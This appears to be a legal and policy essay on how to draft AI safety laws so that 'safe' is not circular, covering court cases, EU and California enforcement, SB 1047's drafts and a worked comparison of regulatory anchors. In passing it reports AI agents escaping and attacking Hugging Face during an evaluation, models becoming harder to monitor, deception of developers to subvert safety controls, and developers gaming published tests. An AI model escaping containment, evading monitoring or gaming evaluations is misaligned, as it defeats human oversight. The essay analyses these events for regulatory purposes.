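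No judge ruled on any of these arguments in the spring. xAI, the US Justice Department (which had joined the case on xAI's side) and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked the court to suspend its deadlines because legislators might amend or replace the law before it took effect. A magistrate judge agreed on 27 April. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that his order protected developers from penalties for anything they did up to 14 days after a future ruling on a preliminary injunction. The Denver Gazette reports that xAI didn't have to request that injunction until 28 days after the state had finished its rules or passed a replacement law. The state had agreed not to enforce the law, which carries penalties of $20,000 per violation, before anyone had decided whether it was too vague.

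### How much may a private body decide?

A statute that lets a private certifier decide what "safe" means faces a different constitutional objection, that legislatures may not hand their power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and the miners' representatives set wages and hours for everyone else in the industry. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a revised law that let producers propose minimum prices but left a public body to approve, reject or change them.

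The Court applied the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided on 27 June 2025. American telecommunications carriers pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services. Every quarter, a private non-profit company projects the fund's expenses and adds up the carriers' revenue estimates. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses these figures to set the share of relevant revenue that each carrier must pay. According to the Supreme Court, that share was 25.2 percent in the first quarter of 2022. Consumers' Research, a non-profit group, argued that Congress had given the FCC too much power and that the FCC had passed too much of that power to the company.

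The Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. It held that the FCC kept all the decision-making authority and used the private company only for "non-binding advice", according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its projections, as the Federalist Society notes.

Horse racing is a closer parallel to AI certification. In 2020 Congress allowed a private authority to write national safety and anti-doping rules for the sport. The Federal Trade Commission had to approve any rules consistent with the statute and couldn't change them. The Fifth Circuit held the scheme unconstitutional in November 2022, largely for that reason. Congress gave the Commission the power to modify the rules the following month, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the amended law in 2023. The Fifth Circuit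 then accepted the rule-making but objected in 2024 to the authority's power to enforce the rules. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set that decision aside and told the court to reconsider the case in light of *Consumers' Research*.

The March 2025 draft of California's SB 813 had the feature that led a court to strike down the original racing law, because the Attorney General could not modify a certifier's plan. The analogy is incomplete because the federal doctrine limits Congress, while state courts apply their own constitutions to state laws. SB 813 also didn't require developers to seek a certificate. But a certificate would have defeated a lawsuit by an injured person who had no say in the certification.

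State courts can be stricter than federal ones. In 1997, the Texas Supreme Court struck down the powers of a cotton growers' foundation that taxed farmers to eradicate the boll weevil. The court asked, among other things, whether a public body could review the foundation's decisions, whether the foundation had a financial interest, and whether it both made rules and applied them to individuals. SB 813's certifiers would have written their own standards and applied them to the developers that paid them. California's courts are generally more lenient, but they still expect the legislature to decide fundamental policy, which arguably includes how much risk the public must bear.

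A legislature can avoid most of this trouble by letting the certifier recommend and an agency decide. But courts applying the doctrine examine the agency's legal powers, and an agency with no engineers of its own might approve whatever the certifier sends it.

### Enforcement in Europe

The EU's rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

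Researchers and civil-society groups had urged the Commission to act early. One of them, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, predicted that the first three to six months would "set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

The AI Office sent its first requests for information that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's firm represents providers that received them, so his date is probably more reliable. One set concerned security, independent evaluation and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

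In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa, describes the requests as binding. Both American companies had told the Commission about their agents' attacks before making them public, but the AI Office found these voluntary explanations insufficient, according to IT之家's Chinese report *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查*. According to Uuk, the office sent follow-up questions in November about how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

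Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the European Commission plans formal proceedings against both companies but may wait until January 2027. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, which suggests it had not yet fined either company or ordered any changes.

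### Enforcement in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. California does not appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53.

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". He also claims that the company created a public nuisance and broke a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

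Neither claim depends on a statute about AI. "Unfair" is one of the vaguest words in business law, but decades of cases have given it some meaning, and a judge can apply it to what OpenAI did in July.

SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the same complaint because it doesn't directly require developers to test models securely. Bonta would have had to find that OpenAI had broken a commitment in its own framework or made a false statement about it. The duty to report incidents may not apply either. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury, but reports of the attack describe a break-in to computer systems. The Act also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert safety controls,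 which might apply depending on how the agents escaped.

Two days after Bonta sued, California published recommendations for AI legislation that included safety and security standards and ongoing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). The state presented them as a response to a gap in federal oversight, but they would also fill a gap in California's own law.

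### Has circularity been the obstacle?

Circularity has not visibly defeated any of these enforcement efforts. The Commission at first lacked the power to act, and then lacked information that only the companies had. California's statute imposed few duties that bore on the attack, so Bonta turned to general law. Colorado suspended its duty and penalty while legislators reconsidered them.

This record may understate the problem, because a rule that nobody can break produces no cases. A developer that follows its own undemanding framework never appears in a list of violations, and neither would one whose certificate made its model safe by definition. The absence of lawsuits over circular standards is therefore weak evidence that they do no harm.

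The planned European proceedings could expose a standard that the companies set for themselves. The AI Act exempts some research from its rules, and the attacks took place during internal testing, so the companies may argue that the rules did not apply. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could reply that the risk assessment had failed. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's code of practice, so if either shows that it met the risk criteria it wrote for itself, the Commission will have to argue that those criteria were wrong.

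## Drafting a safety requirement that a system can fail

Regulators can avoid that kind of argument if the law itself specifies what counts as failure. Legislative drafters already have a rule against circular definitions, but it forbids many harmless definitions and allows some bad ones.

### What the drafting manuals forbid

The Alabama Legislature's *Drafting Style Manual* tells drafters to avoid using a word in its own definition. *Drafting Definitions in Regulations* (Micheli, 2026) gives the same advice. Ken Adams, who wrote a style manual for contracts, found this advice in four textbooks and in a book by Bryan Garner, who calls such definitions "amateurish and question-begging".

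In *A Feature of Defined Terms That Textbooks Get Wrong*, Adams argues that the textbooks are all mistaken about contracts. A dictionary shouldn't explain "chair" with the word "chair", because the reader may not know what a chair is. But a definition in a contract just lets the parties write a short phrase in place of a long one. If "Board" means "the board of directors of the Company", the definition repeats the word without confusing anyone, because readers already know what a board is and only need to know whose board it is.

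In its guidance for federal drafters, Canada's Department of Justice describes statutory definitions as stipulative, which means that the legislature decides what a word will mean in that text. It warns that repeating the word in its own definition may create "a logical loop", but generally sees no problem if the definition limits the word's scope. One of its examples defines "studies" partly as studies undertaken at a university or college.

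These positions are compatible. Repeating a word is harmless if the word keeps its ordinary meaning, that meaning is clear enough for the purpose, and the rest of the definition narrows it. If a statute defines a "safe model" as one that is safe for children under 13, the definition narrows the group of users, but a developer still doesn't know how much risk to a child is too much. Adams accepts that a drafter should replace an unclear noun with something more detailed.

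The rule against repetition also misses some circular definitions. Adams's *Circular Definitions in Contracts* describes a contract that defined a "Bonus Date" as a date on which the company determines that a Bonus Period concludes, and a "Bonus Period" as one that concludes on a Bonus Date. Neither definition contains its own term, but together they are circular. A drafter could also satisfy Alabama's rule by deleting the last two words of the invented clause. "A model is safe if a qualified certifier certifies it" no longer repeats "safe", but the certificate still can't be wrong.

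Other rules in the drafting manuals better address the mistake of defining "safe" as "certified". Pennsylvania's manual forbids giving a word a meaning "wholly foreign to its dictionary meaning", though its section on definitions doesn't forbid repetition. Canada's guidance criticises the country's own Criminal Code for defining "cattle" to include pigs and goats, a similar mistake with less serious consequences.

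Drafters also try not to hide powers in definitions. The Canadian guidance allows a statute to define an "approved container" as one approved by the minister only if another provision gives the minister the power to approve containers. *DP5* (2017), a drafting guide from the New South Wales Parliamentary Counsel's Office, lets a definition of "approved" confer the power by implication, but only for "merely administrative" matters, so that exception does not cover deciding which AI models the public may use.

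### How SB 1047's safety test changed

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener, went through several versions of a safety test in seven months. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as introduced that February, required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". A developer could make one if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one.

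The developer certified its own model, but the test wasn't circular. A capability was hazardous if it made certain harms significantly easier to cause, such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A determination was unreasonable if the developer got it wrong by ignoring a foreseeable risk, including one that a rival had already identified.

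A developer could also make the determination by comparing the new model with one that already had a determination, if the new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark. Because scores had to fall at each step, a chain of such models couldn't gradually become more capable on those benchmarks, as a chain under the EU's code of practice might. But a mistake about the original model would carry over to every weaker model compared with it.

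A developer that couldn't make the determination could still train its model, but it had extra duties, such as being able to shut the model down. The determination was in effect an exemption from those duties. An April draft, reproduced in *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), renamed it a "limited duty exemption" without changing the basic test. The new name was better because it described the legal effect without suggesting that the model was safe.

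The March version of SB 1047 made some allowance for the difficulty of predicting a model's abilities before training. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a developer that had made a good-faith error was treated as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements.

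*Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version the legislature passed in August, had no such exemption. It required developers to take "reasonable care" and prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Earlier drafts had required "reasonable assurance". Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, explains that developers can't foresee every harm.

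Howard (2024) objected in *The definition of 'Artificial Intelligence' in SB 1047* that nobody can reasonably guarantee the safety of a model before someone builds it into a system. The change partly answered this objection, because a developer can take care without guaranteeing the result.

The final bill listed four considerations for judging reasonable care, none of them conclusive:

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol;
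- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks.

Comparing developers makes it harder for any one of them to set itself an easy standard, but it wouldn't help if the whole industry were careless. The protocol also had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them.

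Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His objections mostly concerned which models it covered. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports his complaint that the bill ignored whether a system was used in "high-risk environments". He also thought regulating only large, expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols but wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

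Exactly a year later, SB 53 became law. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but dropped the duty of care and the ban on unreasonable risk, which courts would have applied, and instead relies on a standard that developers write.

### Safe when scientists agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which its introduction describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. According to the institute's announcement, the ban should stay in place until scientists broadly agree that development will happen "safely and controllably" and there is strong public "buy-in".

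Under this wording, development stays illegal until someone shows that both conditions hold, and developers can't lift the ban by certifying themselves. "Controllably" adds a separate requirement, since a system might do no harm and still be impossible to switch off. The statement isn't circular, because the scientists would be agreeing about whether development will be safe, and they could be wrong.

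The statement doesn't define "safely". Suppose 900 of 1,000 researchers agree that a project will be safe. Half of the 900 mean that the chance of catastrophe is below one in a million, and the other half mean below one in a hundred. Their limits differ by a factor of 10,000, even though they all call the project safe. The statement also doesn't specify which scientists count, how many must agree, or how they could get good evidence about systems that nobody is allowed to build.

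These would be serious faults in a statute, but the statement is meant to show how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, and people can oppose one without agreeing on a number. Public support is easier to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that in the campaign's own polling, 64 percent agreed with the statement and 5 percent supported the status quo. To turn "buy-in" into law, a drafter would have to choose the poll question and the percentage required.

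### Five repairs, tested on three models

The invented clause read: "No model may be deployed unless it is safe; a model is safe if a qualified certifier certifies it as safe." A drafter could repair it by tying "safe" to any of five independent anchors. Three imaginary models illustrate the effect of each anchor.

| | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Office work | Chemistry research | Advice on drug doses |
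| Operations used in training | 3 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Expert attempts that obtained working instructions for a nerve agent | 1 of 2,000 | 600 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,000 |
| Failures on a published test of 1,000 weapons questions | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| Dangerous errors in ordinary work | 1 in 5,000 answers | 1 in 5,000 answers | 1 in 50 answers |

Under the original clause, all three pass if their developers find a lenient certifier.

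A requirement can be written as a list of harms, such as "A model is safe unless it gives working instructions for a weapon that could kill 100 people." Cedar passes, while Ash and Birch fail. Ash fails because it gave such instructions once in 2,000 attempts, and the list sets no acceptable rate. SB 1047 was less strict because it excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

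The main drawback of a list is that it is narrow. Cedar's wrong doses could kill patients, but the clause covers only weapons. Adding "other harms of comparable severity", as SB 1047 did, probably wouldn't cover Cedar either, because Cedar harms one patient at a time. SB 53's duty to report incidents is similarly narrow and may not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

A requirement could set a numerical threshold, such as "A model is safe if its training used no more than 10²⁶ operations." Only Ash fails this test, although Birch is far more dangerous. The number will also become obsolete. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model as capable as Ash would need 10²⁶ operations after one year and about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after two, and both models would pass. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ is becoming obsolete in the opposite way, because it covers many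 models that are no longer near the frontier. Both the EU and California use thresholds to select models for closer attention, which is more sensible than using them to define safety.

A requirement can prescribe a test: "A model is safe if it fails no more than 5 of the 1,000 questions in the agency's published test." Ash and Birch pass. Birch does well because its developer trained it on the published questions. Cedar fails because it tries to answer 40 of the questions, although chemists find that none of its instructions would work.

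Companies have gamed official tests before. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The test was objective and repeatable, but Volkswagen knew the test conditions and could write software to detect them.

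Naming an outside decision-maker, as in "A model is safe if the Public Risk Commission finds it safe," would merely replace one certifier with another. The commission needs a question that it can get wrong, such as whether the model would increase the number of injuries people suffer. Suppose people doing the same work make dangerous errors in one answer out of 500. The commission approves Ash because its errors are rarer and few people could repeat the experts' one success. It refuses Birch because of the nerve agent, and Cedar because it makes dangerous errors ten times as often as people do.

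This version gives sensible results for all three models, but only if the commissioners are competent and independent. The usual danger is capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. SB 1047 would have created a nine-member board and barred members from having a financial interest in a company it regulated, though it reserved one seat for someone from the AI industry. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how capture can happen. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A congressional investigation later criticised the arrangement's conflicts of interest.

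A *duty of conduct* could read, "No developer may deploy a model without taking reasonable care to prevent injuries." Ash's developer would meet this requirement if it had found and fixed the fault behind the one successful attempt. Birch's developer would fail it if it had run only the published test, even though a rival had warned that such models could help make nerve agents. Suppose Cedar's developer had pharmacists check 50 answers, and they found no dangerous errors. If one in 50 of Cedar's answers were dangerously wrong, a check of that size would still find no errors about 36 percent of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). A court would have to decide whether checking 50 answers was reasonable.

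A duty of conduct may be a weak deterrent if penalties come only after something goes wrong. SB 1047's August amendments allowed civil penalties for breaching the duty only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, which would be $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million. Courts could still have ordered a developer to stop, but a developer that expected no penalty unless its carelessness caused harm or an imminent threat might have taken the risk.

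| Definition of "safe" or duty | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A certifier's decision | Pass | Pass | Pass | The certificate can't be wrong |
| List of harms | Fail | Fail | Pass | Narrowness |
| Numerical threshold | Fail | Pass | Pass | Obsolescence |
| Prescribed test | Pass | Pass | Fail | Gaming |
| Outside decision-maker | Pass | Fail | Fail | Capture |
| Duty of conduct | Pass | Fail | For a court to decide | Weak deterrence |

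### Approving models like aircraft

A drafter can combine anchors so that one makes up for another's weakness. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes such a scheme for the most capable models, based on how the FAA approves new types of aircraft.

1. A developer planning to train a model above a large computing threshold applies for permission. The regulator checks its security and its forecast of the model's abilities.
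2. While the regulator monitors training, the two sides write a "certification basis". The regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the experiments take place and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a document setting out where the developer may deploy it and what precautions must continue.

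The proposal describes a product under such a regime as one that must be "certified safe". An approved model could still turn out not to meet a written requirement, so approval doesn't make a model safe by definition. The computing threshold only determines which models enter the process, so nobody treats a smaller model as safe just because it is small.

*Certified Safe* identifies writing the requirements as one of the main difficulties, because they must be "demonstrable, specific, and comprehensive". These aims conflict. For example, it is hard to demonstrate that a system meets a requirement as broad as "The model must not help anyone commit mass murder". "The model must refuse these 1,000 requests" is specific and demonstrable, but it doesn't cover other requests a murderer might make.

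The proposal's historical example shows what happens when a list of tests is too short. In 1937 an American company, S.E. Massengill, tested a new liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and shipped it across the country. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. The following year, Congress required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. But the agency had only 60 days to reject a drug, so its delays could favour the manufacturer.

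The proposal's case for copying the FAA is weaker than it looks. It credits the agency's process with a remarkable record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure excludes deaths in the 737 MAX crashes because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian, even though the FAA had certified the aircraft. The figure also predates the January 2025 collision over Washington that killed 67 people, though that accident alone doesn't discredit how the FAA certifies aircraft designs.

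The proposal also lets the developer help write the certification basis during training, when the developer may already know how early versions of the model perform. A drafter could let the developer comment but have the regulator set the pass marks before training starts.

A combined version of the invented clause might read:

1. No developer may use a model outside a sealed test environment without the commission's approval if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or if people will use it for chemistry, biology or medicine.
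2. The commission must approve a model if it meets all of these conditions, and must otherwise refuse it:
   - Experts chosen by the commission, using unpublished questions, obtain working instructions for a weapon that could kill 100 people in no more than 2 of 2,000 attempts.
   - The model makes dangerous errors no more often than qualified people doing the same work.
   - The developer has reported every serious fault it knows about.
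3. A developer that breaks these rules must pay a penalty, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

Ash passes if the developers disclose their models' faults. Birch fails the first condition with 600 successful attempts, and Cedar fails the second. The requirement limits the number of successes because one success in 2,000 attempts doesn't prove that the underlying rate is below one in 1,000. Its opening words deliberately cover more than deployed systems, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

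The redraft never uses the word "safe". It could define an "approved model" as one that the commission has approved, which the Canadian guidance would allow because paragraph 2 grants the power to approve. The list of harms is still too short, because a model that could shut down a power grid might meet every condition. The commission would therefore need the power to add requirements for future applicants.

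### A checklist for drafters

1. Replace every defined term with its definition until none is left. If a term comes back, rewrite its definition.
2. Name a fact about a model that would make its approval wrong, and another that would make a refusal wrong.
3. Try the text on a small dangerous model, a large harmless one, and one whose developer has seen the test.
4. Specify who sets each number, and don't let the developer change it after seeing results.
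5. Decide what happens if the regulator does nothing before its deadline.
6. Grant powers of approval in their own section, not in a definition.
7. Set a date for reviewing each threshold, and make sure that penalties don't depend on someone getting hurt first.
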